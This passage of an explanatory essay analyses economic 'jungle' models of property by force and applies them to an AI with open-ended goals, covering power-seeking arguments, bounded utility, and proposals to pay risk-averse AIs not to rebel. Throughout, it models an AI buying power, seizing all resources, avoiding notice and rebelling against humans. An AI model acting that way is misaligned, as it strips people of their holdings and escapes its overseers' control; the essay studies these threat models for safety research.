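This equilibrium is wasteful. If the stronger agent gave up half of its good 1 and the weaker one collected half a unit of good 3 from the pile, each agent would have half a unit of everything. The stronger agent would be no worse off, and the weaker one's utility would rise from 0 to ½. If the stronger agent can take from the weaker one and the pile at the same time, it takes the whole stock, which raises its utility from ½ to 1 and leaves the weaker agent's at 0.

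Houba and colleagues therefore redefine equilibrium so that an agent can take from the pile and any number of weaker agents at once, as in Richter and Rubinstein's strong jungle equilibrium. They prove that the equilibria under this definition are exactly the strongest-first allocations. Both definitions require each agent to have a best bundle from everything stronger agents don't hold.

The theorem assumes much less than the uniqueness result for smooth jungles. It requires only that each agent's capacity is finite, its ranking is consistent and small changes in a bundle don't make the ranking jump. More doesn't have to be better, and an agent can like several bundles equally well. But its conclusion is also weaker, because when agents have several best bundles, there can be more than one strongest-first allocation, and some may be inefficient.

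Goods that are only useful together also make it harder to say whether a strong agent has left anything. *A Top Dog Tale with Preference Complementarities* (Randon and Simmons, 2016) has an example with three people and one unit each of three goods. The first person needs equal amounts of goods 2 and 3, the second needs goods 1 and 3, and the third needs goods 1 and 2. If the first person gets all of goods 2 and 3, a whole unit of good 1 remains. However the other two divide it, neither can use it, because the first person has the goods they need to combine it with.

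This happens in a jungle if the first person is strongest. That person doesn't want good 1 and leaves all of it, but everyone else is still as badly off as if they had nothing. Randon and Simmons show that voluntary trade in a market can support the same allocation when people start with sufficiently unequal endowments. The allocation is also Pareto efficient, since helping either of the others would require taking something from the first person. So the weak can end up without a usable share even when trade is voluntary and the outcome is efficient.

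### When the strong keep what they do not use

The table assumed that agents take only what makes them better off. Without that assumption, a satiation point of 4 guarantees weaker agents very little. An agent with the utility function min(*x*, 4) is equally happy with four units, seven or ten. The allocations (4, 4, 2), (7, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 0) are therefore all strongest-first allocations, and no weaker agent can take the surplus. Richter and Rubinstein's pie example avoids this problem because an agent is worse off with more than its favourite share.

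Houba and colleagues call it withholding when a strong agent keeps goods it doesn't use. Their example has 2 units of one good and 1 of another, say two tonnes of sand and one tonne of cement. The stronger agent makes mortar from equal amounts of both, so its utility is min(*sand*, *cement*). The weaker agent can use either material alone, and its utility is √*sand* + √*cement*.

The stronger agent takes the cement and at least one tonne of sand. The other tonne of sand makes no difference to it. If it keeps *ε* of that tonne, the weaker agent gets 1 − *ε* and has a utility of √(1 − *ε*). Every *ε* from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. The stronger agent's utility is 1 in all of them, and the weaker agent's ranges from 0 to 1. Only the equilibrium with *ε* = 0 is efficient. Reaching it from any of the others requires a gift, because the weaker agent can't take the sand and has nothing the stronger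 one wants in return.

The stronger agent would lose nothing by giving the spare sand to the weaker one or by keeping it, so the model can't settle which it would do, and Houba and colleagues leave the question open. Who holds the sand at the start can then matter, because the stronger agent has no reason to take spare sand from the weaker one or to give up spare sand it already has. It would give up the sand if storing it were even slightly burdensome, and would keep it if there were even a small chance of needing it later.

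The stronger agent leaves the spare sand partly because cement is scarce. If a second tonne of cement turned up, the stronger agent would take it and all the sand, and the weaker agent would get nothing. Increasing the total stock could therefore make the weaker agent worse off.

A strong agent that is indifferent to a weaker one doesn't necessarily do all the harm it could do without losing anything. Crettez found that jungle equilibria aren't always "Pareto-minimal", meaning that nobody can become worse off without someone else becoming better off. In the building example with *ε* = 0, the stronger agent could hurt the weaker one by hoarding sand and lose nothing itself, but it doesn't.

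In an earlier working-paper version of *Pareto Efficiency in the Jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2014) separate what an agent holds from what it consumes. They assume that an agent judges its holdings by the best bundle it could consume from them. Anything beyond that bundle is an excess holding. They find that there is always at least one equilibrium without excess holdings, and that no equilibrium has excess holdings if more of every good always makes every agent better off.

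A strong agent that always wants more of everything has a use for everything it holds, but unless something limits how much it can hold, it takes everything and leaves the weak nothing. If the agent can have enough, it might leave something, but it might also keep a surplus it has no use for. Piccione and Rubinstein avoid both problems only because their agents, who always want more, can't hold more than they can consume.

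Houba and colleagues relate the problem to the philosopher John Locke's 1690 argument that legitimate property is incompatible with waste. An efficient jungle would satisfy this requirement. Locke also held that people may take from the common stock only if "enough, and as good" remains for others, and the jungle violates that condition. An agent can meet the first requirement while violating the second, for example by taking all ten units of grain and benefiting from every one of them.

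Gifts can't always make the outcome efficient. Suppose there is one sack of wheat and one sack of rye. The stronger agent has room for one sack in total and doesn't care which grain it contains. The weaker agent has room for both sacks but prefers a mixture, with a utility of √*wheat* + √*rye*. If the stronger agent takes all the wheat, the weaker one gets all the rye and a utility of 1. If each agent had half a sack of each grain, the weaker one's utility would be about 1.41 and the stronger one's would not change. They would have to trade half a sack of wheat for half a sack of rye, because a gift of wheat alone would make the stronger agent worse off.

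The weaker agent can't offer anything extra to encourage the trade, because the stronger one has no room for it. Houba and colleagues again leave open whether the stronger agent would agree. Piccione had noticed a similar problem, writing in his closing remarks to Piccione and Rubinstein that a jungle without production can be inefficient if the strongest agent's utility is linear, as it is here.

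This case depends on the stronger agent liking wheat and rye exactly equally. If it liked wheat even slightly better, it would take all the wheat and refuse to swap any of it. The weaker agent would still have a utility of 1, but the allocation would now be efficient, because a swap would make the stronger agent worse off.

The chance to trade can even give a strong agent a reason to take things it wouldn't otherwise want to hold. In an example from Houba and Luttens, two agents share 4 units of each of two goods. The stronger agent's utility is the product of its two amounts, and the weaker one's is the sum of the square roots of its amounts. The stronger agent can seize any bundle with 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ ≤ 16, and property rights protect the rest.

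If there were no trade afterwards, the stronger agent would seize (2, 8/3), leaving the weaker one with (2, 4/3) and a utility of about 2.57. If the stronger agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer after the seizure, it seizes (1, 4) instead. It likes this bundle less, but taking it leaves the weaker agent with (3, 0) and a utility of only 1.73. The weaker agent will then accept any trade that leaves it no worse off. After the trade, the stronger agent has 3¼ units of each good and the weaker one has ¾ of each, which still gives the weaker agent a utility of 1.73.

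This motive exists only if the weak have something that the strong want and can't take. In the building example, the weaker agent has no such thing, so the stronger agent has no reason to withhold the spare sand to get something in return, and no reason to give it away.

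## What happens when the strongest agent is an AI with an open-ended goal?

If an AI is stronger than every human and would still gain from the last unit of a resource, it takes all of that resource. Gans shows this in a version of the jungle model, then considers an AI that starts out weak and must use resources to become stronger. That AI may stop before it becomes the strongest, depending on how the resources needed to gain more power compare with what the next humans it would overtake hold. Both results can hold even if the AI's reward is bounded.

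### An AI in the jungle

Gans circulated his article as a working paper in 2018, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2026. The working paper describes an economy with a continuum of humans, so many that no single person holds a noticeable share of the resource. Each person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1, and the function *f*(*s*) describes how much the humans at each strength hold. If *f*(*s*) = 10 everywhere, for example, the weakest tenth of the population holds 1 unit, as does every other tenth, for a total of 10 units.

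The economy also has one AI, which starts with nothing. Its payoff, π(*x*; θ), depends on the amount *x* of the resource it holds and on its technology θ. More of the resource never lowers the payoff, and better technology raises the gain from an extra unit. The payoff doesn't depend directly on the AI's strength or on what happens to the humans.

Gans uses the definition of equilibrium from Houba and colleagues, which lets a strong agent rob any number of weaker ones at once. He keeps Piccione and Rubinstein's assumptions that taking uses up no resources and that agents don't form coalitions.

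Proposition 1 applies if the AI is stronger than each human and its payoff is still rising when it has the whole stock, *X*. The AI then has everything in the only equilibrium.

The proof, which Gans omits as trivial, is short. Suppose the AI has less than *X*. It can take the rest because everyone else is weaker. Its payoff never falls as *x* grows and is still rising at *X*, so the payoff is higher at *X* than at any smaller amount. The AI therefore takes the rest, and no allocation that leaves the humans anything is an equilibrium.

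The condition needs to cover only the last unit because the AI can take everything at once. Suppose the tower builder, who needs four tonnes of steel per tower, finds 12 tonnes. The ninth, tenth and eleventh are useless without the twelfth, but the builder takes them all because the twelfth completes a third tower.

This condition is non-satiation, not unbounded utility, so the AI takes everything whether its payoff is *x* or the bounded *x*/(1 + *x*). Gans mentions "open ended" or linear preferences for paperclips when he discusses Bostrom's story, but his proposition doesn't require a linear payoff.

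### How technology creates a use for everything

A real paperclip factory doesn't satisfy the second condition, because it needs certain metals and equipment but has no use for most of what people own. With today's technology, a paperclip maker would stop taking things long before it had everything, even if it always preferred more paperclips.

Gans's answer is that the AI can improve the technology. It might learn to turn wood products into metal suitable for paperclips, for instance. He lets the AI spend an amount θ of the resource on research, after which it can use *r*(θ) units in total, including the ones it spent. More research never reduces *r*, but each further unit of research adds no more than the one before. The AI is still stronger than everyone else, so all it has to decide is how much research to do. What it has left for paperclips is

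*r*(θ) − θ.

It continues until one more unit of research would make only one more unit usable, or until it can use the whole stock.

Suppose there are 10 tonnes of material. The AI can use only 2 at first, and *r*(θ) after spending θ tonnes on research. If *r*(θ) = 2 + 2√θ, it makes the most paperclips by spending 1 tonne on research. It can then use 4 tonnes, including the 1 spent on research, so it makes paperclips from 3 and the humans get 6. If *r*(θ) = 2 + 8√θ, the same tonne of research makes all 10 tonnes usable. The AI makes paperclips from 9 and the humans get nothing.

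So better technology can remove a natural limit on what the AI takes, but only if the gains from research cover the resources it uses, all the way to the last tonne. In the first case they don't, and the AI leaves more than half of the material alone even though its goal of making paperclips has no limit. The argument that a sufficiently advanced AI would find a use for everything therefore depends on research having high enough returns. Gans assumes that such returns are possible but doesn't estimate them.

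### What it pays to become powerful

Proposition 1 also assumes that the AI is already the strongest. Gans points out that a newly switched-on AI would have a goal but no special means of taking things from others, so its strength might be 0. He then lets the AI buy strength. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) units of the resource, and each further unit of strength costs at least as much as the one before. The AI could spend the resource on anything from clever trading to violence.

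An AI with strength *y* can take what all humans weaker than *y* hold. Write *F*(*y*) for that total, which is the area under *f* from 0 to *y*. The AI's payoff is then π(*N*(*y*)), where

*N*(*y*) = *F*(*y*) − *c*(*y*)

is what it has left for paperclips. If π is strictly increasing, whichever *y* gives the highest *N*(*y*) also gives the highest payoff. The shape of π drops out, and it makes no difference whether the payoff is *x*, log(1 + *x*) or *x*/(1 + *x*).

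A little more strength brings in *f*(*y*) per unit of strength, since that is what the next humans hold, and costs *c*′(*y*), the slope of the cost function. The AI gains from going further whenever *f*(*y*) > *c*′(*y*). Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to choose full power, *y* = 1:

(i) *f*′(*s*) ≤ *c*″(*s*) for all *s*, and *f*(1) > *c*′(1); or

(ii) *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for all *s*.

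Condition (ii) means that every step up the ranking brings the AI a net gain. Condition (i) means that the net gain per step never grows as the AI becomes stronger, and that it is still positive at the last step. The gain must then be positive at every earlier step too, so condition (i) implies condition (ii). The only advantage of condition (i) is that someone who knows the gain never grows needs to check only the last step.

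Suppose *f*(*s*) = 10 throughout and nobody else holds anything, so that the stock is 10 units.

| Cost of strength *s* | AI's payoff | Strength chosen | Takes | Spends on power | Has left | Humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*s*² | always rising | 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 10*s*² | always rising | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2*s*² | satiated at 2 | about 0.21 | 2.09 | 0.09 | 2 | 7.91 |

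In the first row, the last step uses 4 units per unit of strength and brings in 10, so the AI continues to the maximum. In the second, a further step uses 20*s* per unit of strength, which reaches 10 at *s* = 0.5, so the AI stops there. It would gain from having the other five units, but getting them would use more than five. In the third, it stops when 10*y* − 2*y*² = 2.

The result in the third row depends on the earlier assumption that an agent takes only what makes it better off. Every strength from 0.21 to 1 leaves the AI with at least 2 units, so it is indifferent among them, and the argument that the shape of the payoff does not matter no longer applies. The AI must also be sure that it has its 2 units, a difficulty that Gans takes from Bostrom.

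Condition (ii) is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose power costs 2*s*² and humans between 0.4 and 0.6 hold only a tenth as much as the others, so *f* is 1 there and 10 elsewhere. Taking from this middle group costs the AI more than it gains, so its net holding falls from 3.68 to 3.48 units as it passes them. It continues because taking from the richer humans above them raises its net holding to 6.2 units.

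The distribution of holdings can also give the strongest humans some protection. If *f*(*s*) = 20(1 − *s*), the stock is still 10 units, but the strong hold less than the weak. If reaching power *s* uses up 2*s*² units, the AI now stops at about 0.83, because the people above that point hold too little to justify the extra power needed to take it. Together they keep about 0.28 units.

The AI will stop at partial power only if *c* eventually rises faster than *F*. If *f*(*s*) = 10 and strength costs a constant 8 per unit, the AI wants full power, and if strength costs 12 per unit, it wants none. An AI whose first successes made later ones easier would also want either full power or none. Gans rules this out by assuming that each step costs at least as much as the last, which is a substantive claim about how such a system would gain power.

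Gans remarks that in this version the AI takes everything because it devotes enough resources to becoming the most powerful agent, not because it devotes them all to paperclips. In the first row of the table, it devotes a fifth of the stock to power. He later drops the assumption that the AI can increase its own power directly, and then argues that it might choose not to increase its power at all.

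### Could the AI keep its share if it stopped early?

In the second row, the AI has strength 0.5 and holds 2.5 units. Half of the humans are stronger, and by the rules of the jungle any of them who wants more can take those units, so stopping there is not an equilibrium. The formula for *N*(*y*) includes what the AI can take from others but not what others can take from it, even though Gans says that a new AI couldn't protect its holdings and that power would help it protect them.

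The model also needs some reason why humans don't take from each other. If every human always wanted more, the strongest would have taken everything before the AI arrived, and *f*(*s*) = 10 could not last.

If each human is satisfied with *f*(*s*), the stronger half have no use for the AI's 2.5 units, and it can stop safely at 0.5. Humans might instead respect one another's property, perhaps because of a legal system that the AI can ignore. The AI can then stop safely only if the stronger humans would let it keep what it took, but people who enforce property rights among themselves would probably want to recover stolen goods.

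If the humans would take everything back, the AI has to choose between full power and nothing, which can make it more dangerous. Suppose reaching power *s* uses up 8*s*² units. An AI with secure holdings would stop at *s* = 0.625, with 3.125 units left for paperclips, and the humans above it would keep 3.75. An AI with insecure holdings would go on to full power, where it would have only 2 units left but could keep them, and the humans would lose everything. If reaching power *s* uses up 12*s*² units, full power takes more than the whole stock, so an AI with insecure holdings has no reason to try.

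The effect of strong humans therefore depends on how many resources it takes to gain power. They deter the AI if it lacks the resources to overtake them, but if it has enough, the threat they pose gives it a reason to keep gaining power after it would otherwise have stopped.

### Early takings have to pay for later power

Full power may be worth its cost and still be out of reach, because the AI starts with nothing. Gans therefore adds that what it has already taken must cover the cost of the next step. For every strength *y* on the way up,

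*F*(*y*) > *c*(*y* + d*y*),

where d*y* is a small further increase. The first step has to be free, or *c*(0) = 0, since there are no earlier takings to pay for it. Gans notes that philosophers usually fill this gap by supposing that the AI persuades people to give it resources or trades services for them.

If the first step is free, condition (ii) ensures that the AI can pay for every later step, because each one brings in more than it costs. Gans also requires *c* to have no sudden jumps or kinks. A jump could stop the AI even when full power would leave it better off. Suppose power costs 2*s*² up to a strength of 0.3, but passing that point costs an extra 5 units, perhaps because everyone above it has armed guards. At 0.3 the AI has taken 3 units and spent 0.18, which leaves 2.82. Full power would eventually leave it with 3, so it would like to go on, but it can't pay the 5 units. A loan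 of a little over 2 units could let it continue and take everything.

The distribution of wealth among humans also matters. If the strongest humans hold almost all of it, an AI that relied on theft alone would get stuck, because it couldn't take enough from the weak to become able to rob the strong. This is true even if the total wealth is the same. The AI could avoid the problem if it could also earn money by working for the rich.

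The model doesn't include time, so it doesn't describe what humans do while the AI is gaining power. If stronger humans can seize the AI's early takings before it turns them into power, meeting the condition on financing isn't enough, and the AI must also act quickly or avoid notice.

### Is power useful for most goals?

In Gans's model, the AI's payoff doesn't include power, and the AI acquires power only because it leads to more paperclips. Omohundro and Bostrom argued much more broadly that some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for nearly any final goal. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. If this is true, an AI doesn't need a goal as peculiar as making paperclips to behave like the one in Proposition 2.

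*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) formalises the idea by counting reward functions. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots and stay at whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two spots. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers the room in the other four. The paper's theorem generalises this example. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second.

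The theorem concerns keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture from it that agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, as Thorstad (2026) emphasises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He also objects to inferring what agents want by counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most rearrangements of the rewards. Either there is an easy way to make most agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. The second seems much more likely, since nobody would expect a paperclip maker to enter Dreamland just because it contains many states.

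In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim without relying on that kind of environment. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Often, though, two situations can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which has an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting which option an agent will choose therefore requires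 knowing something about its goals.

The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty avoids this difficulty. Whatever an expected-utility maximiser wants, it won't prefer any other position to that one, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. His framework has finitely many outcomes, so every utility function in it is bounded. The attraction of power therefore doesn't depend on an unbounded reward, and neither does Proposition 1. Tarsney concedes that treating resources as useful for any end involves some idealisation, and he doesn't endorse the whole argument from power-seeking to catastrophe.

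Even if power would help an agent achieve a goal, the agent may have other goals that count against taking it. Thorstad says money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that an AI would pursue power so far, and care so little about the consequences, that it would disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that advanced systems needn't be so single-minded, and reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows the model can recognise the right answer in conversation, but its conduct when it had something to gain would be stronger evidence.

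*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal. The paper replies to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires produce only a bias towards certain choices. It derives the direction of the AI's incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, but concedes that we can't predict what the AI will do without also knowing how strong the incentive is.

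A small change to Gans's model shows how much the AI's weight on human holdings matters. Suppose power costs 2*s*², and the AI's payoff is the units it has for paperclips plus *w* for every unit that humans keep. At strength *y*, the AI gains from becoming stronger only if 10 − 4*y* > 10*w*. If *w* is 1, it takes nothing. If *w* is 0.8, it stops at a strength of 0.5 and leaves the humans with 5 units. But at any weight up to 0.6 it takes everything, so an AI could care about a human's unit half as much as its own and still leave humans with nothing.

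If the AI has a second goal, the shape of its payoff from paperclips matters again. Suppose *w* is only 0.1. An AI that values *x* units of paperclip material at *x* takes all 10 units. If it values them at *x*/(1 + *x*) instead, it takes about 2.1 units and leaves 7.9, because the gain from more paperclips soon falls below the value it places on what humans would lose. The AI can also stop early when the payoff has no upper limit. With log(1 + *x*), it takes about 7.2 units. Squashing only the paperclip part of the payoff changes how the AI trades paperclips off against everything else, whereas squashing the whole payoff would leave its choice unchanged.

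## Does a bounded reward or a finite target hold back an uncertain AI?

A bounded reward can hold back an AI that isn't sure it would win, but only if the AI also has something to lose. The bound limits how far a bigger prize can make up for a smaller chance of success. A finite target, such as a million paperclips, also discourages risky attempts, but the AI may still take every free resource to become more certain that it has reached the target.

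### The lowest acceptable chance of success

In the jungle, a stronger agent that tries to take something always gets it. Suppose instead that an AI has a share *s* that it can keep for certain, and that it could try to seize the whole stock, *X*. If the attempt fails, the AI ends up with nothing. With a probability *p* of success, the attempt has an expected utility of

*p* × *u*(*X*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(0),

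while keeping the share has a utility of *u*(*s*). Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of success at which the AI would make the attempt:

p* = [*u*(*s*) − *u*(0)] / [*u*(*X*) − *u*(0)].

Multiplying all the utilities by a thousand leaves p* unchanged, so large reward numbers aren't dangerous in themselves. The value of p* depends on how much of the gain from having *X* the AI already gets from having *s*. The table gives p* for a sure share of 10 units.

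| Utility of *x* units | *X* = 100 | *X* = 1,000 | *X* = 1 million | Limit as *X* grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| log(1 + *x*) | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 − e^(−*x*/10) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 − e^(−*x*/1,000,000) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.000016 | 0.00001 |

As *X* grows, the top of the fraction stays the same. If utility is unbounded, the bottom grows without limit and p* falls to zero. If utility is increasing but never exceeds some number *B*, then p* never falls below

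[*u*(*s*) − *u*(0)] / [*B* − *u*(0)],

which is above zero.

The last row shows that a distant bound can have little effect. With 100 units at stake, that AI would gamble on a 10% chance, just as the first one would. The logarithmic AI would need a 52% chance, although its utility has no upper limit. When the stock is known, an AI's willingness to gamble depends mainly on how quickly its utility flattens out over that stock. Whether utility is bounded becomes decisive only when there is no limit to how large the prize might be.

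A bound doesn't help if the AI expects to get nothing by behaving well. In the formula, *s* is then zero, so p* is also zero whatever the utility function, and the AI will rebel at any odds unless failure would leave it even worse off. A bound also doesn't stop an AI that is certain to win from taking everything.

### What goes wrong without a bound

In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell examines the view that it is worth giving up any good outcome for even a tiny chance of a large enough prize. An agent with unbounded utility has such preferences if the prizes can be large enough, because for any chance above zero, some prize brings p* below it.

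The classic example is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The game ends on toss *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then 2ⁿ, so each possible length adds 1 to the expected prize. The length has no limit, so the expected prize is infinite. An agent with *u*(*x*) = *x* would give up any finite amount to play once, although the game always pays a finite prize.

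Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that infinite utilities are not to blame. They object that such an agent can't give the game any value that an outcome could have, and that its preferences violate what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, this principle says that if you would prefer one option to another whichever of a list of possibilities turned out to be true, you should prefer it before you find out, even if the list is endless.

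Suppose the agent has a ticket for one St Petersburg game and can give up 1 unit to exchange it for a ticket to a second, independent game. The tickets are equally good, so the agent refuses to waste the unit. But it knows that once it sees the result of the first game, it will wish it had made the exchange, because any prize it wins will be finite and the unplayed game has infinite expected value.

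The problem gets worse for an AI that has to work out what sort of world it is in. A Solomonoff-like prior gives some probability to every world that a computer program could simulate, and less to worlds that need longer programs. But a short program can describe an enormous number. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and proves that under such a prior, a computable utility function has a well-defined expected utility if and only if the function is bounded.

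De Blanc (2009) concludes in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an AI cannot use expected utility to choose between policies (complete plans for responding to whatever it observes) if its utility is unbounded, computable and dependent only on what it perceives. He mentions several ways to avoid this, such as considering fewer possible worlds or giving the AI a utility function that no computer could calculate. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

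If leaving people alone and robbing them both have undefined expected utility, the theory doesn't rank one above the other, so an unbounded reward doesn't imply that an AI would take everything. A real system would have to use an approximation, and what it did could depend on how the approximation handled very large and very unlikely prizes. The expected utilities would be defined if the AI were certain that the resource could never exceed some fixed amount, but an AI that assigns some probability to every computable world can't be certain of that.

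Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded* defends unbounded utility by proposing revised axioms that allow both kinds. These axioms might make unbounded utility easier to justify, but they wouldn't make the agent any more cautious, since p* still falls to zero.

A bounded utility function can still leave an agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, and replaces its reward with a general utility function. In one case, the agent should act eventually but always does better by waiting one step longer. For example, acting on day *n* might have a utility of 1 − 1/*n*, and never acting a utility of 0. Utility never exceeds 1, but there is no best day to act. To guarantee that a best policy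 exists, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they match for long enough.

### The price of a bound

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who starts with a good outcome that is certain and repeatedly accepts a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. If each step cuts the chance by 1% of its current value, the chance is below one in a million after 1,375 steps. Someone who believes that every step is an improvement, and that a series of improvements makes the last option better than the first, must prefer the one-in-a-million chance to the certainty. Beckstead and Thomas call this preference reckless, and show that avoiding it requires rejecting at least one of those two beliefs.

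One alternative is to deny that improvements add up, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The other, called timidity, is to refuse some step no matter how large the prize. Bounded utility is timid in this sense. For example, with *u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/10), an agent that is sure of 100 units has a utility of about 0.99995. It would refuse a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing them for any prize, because the gamble's expected utility can't exceed 0.9999.

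That seems a poor way to run a charity or a hospital, but it could be useful in an AI that might otherwise try to seize everything.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be timid about the resources under their own control, then paying them for their work. The payments give a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, something to lose. The suggested utility function for wealth *w* is

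*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*),

where a larger *α* makes the AI more risk-averse. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it already is. Paying such an AI therefore doesn't make it bolder.

In the main example, *α* is 0.01 per dollar. The AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it an arbitrarily large fortune and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks that people have only a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay it *x* dollars. It cooperates if

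0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

and $394 is enough. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility and the same beliefs would want 98% of the universe.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the rebellion succeeds and *q* the chance that the payment arrives. If the prize for rebelling is large enough, a payment works when

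*x* > −ln(1 − *p*/*q*) / *α*.

With *q* at 90%, $82 would be enough. If *p* is at least as large as *q*, no payment can match an arbitrarily large prize. The scheme therefore fails with an AI that is almost certain to win, the case Gans describes in his first proposition. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker AIs to come first and thinks people could pay them to reveal their real goals or help with safety research.

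The AI's exact attitude to risk needn't matter much. If *α* is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable system. An AI can also be too cautious. If *α* is high enough, it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating.

If a small payment from its developers can buy an AI's cooperation, other people might try to buy it too. Forethought replies that the AI would care much more about an offer's credibility than its size. If the AI thinks its developers' $394 has a 51% chance of arriving and an outsider's offer has at most a 50% chance, the outsider can't win it over even by promising the universe. But the same calculation would favour an outsider whom the AI trusted slightly more than its developers.

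Another objection is that much useful work involves taking risks. Forethought compares the AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus encourages bolder choices with the fund's money. The comparison is reasonable for work an employer can measure, but a bonus is harder to design for safety research that nobody can yet evaluate. For that, the proposal suggests audits and payments made years later, once people know whether the work was good.

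An AI that is timid about its own resources could also become timid in pursuing its goals. If it cared only about human welfare and was risk-averse about that, it might disobey an instruction that would do a lot of good but slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Payment wouldn't always solve this, according to the proposal, which recommends that companies not combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

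A sophisticated AI might keep these preferences, even though Forethought admits that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. The preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI by offering it a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Repeating the gamble many times wouldn't change its choice either, because an AI that dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes taking all of them together.

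### Can training make an AI risk-averse?

Recent language models seem to be moving the other way, toward risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and various guaranteed amounts. A model is indifferent when the guaranteed amount is the *s* for which p* equals one half. That amount was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, the last of which they count as risk-neutral. Many of the newest models appeared to treat the number of tokens as the utility, but Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context.

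The lotteries were mostly hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the results may not predict what models do as agents. A model that answers a lottery problem by calculating the average prize may just be doing the arithmetic the question seems to call for. Still, the results give no reason to expect risk aversion to appear by itself as models improve.

Developers would have to use small prizes to teach an AI risk aversion, since they can't offer it real opportunities to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether risk aversion learned this way carries over to large prizes. Training used prizes of up to $100, and the tests included sums far larger than the world economy. Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose the safer "cooperate" option in about 2% of the situations with the highest stakes. The best methods raised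 this to about 70%. Cheap training therefore made a large difference, but an AI that chose to rebel in even a tenth of its real opportunities would be very dangerous.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model risk-averse by training it to act like a described character. They wrote a short constitution with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and put it in the instructions of one copy of the model. They then trained a second copy, without the constitution, to respond as the first would. The training situations were open-ended and left out the menus of numerical gambles that the benchmark uses.

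The results depended heavily on the model. The two Gemma models came to behave much like the copies with the constitution, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On Gemma, training directly on gambles did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious in every case designed to test whether it had learned the right amount of risk aversion. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards.

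Another difficulty is that an AI can want several things at once. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a person's need for oxygen has a limit, but the same person may also want to improve the world without limit. If even one of an AI's preferences can't be satisfied, the whole set can't be satisfied.

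The effect on gambles can stay hidden until the stakes are high. Suppose an AI has the utility function

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/10) + *x*/1000,

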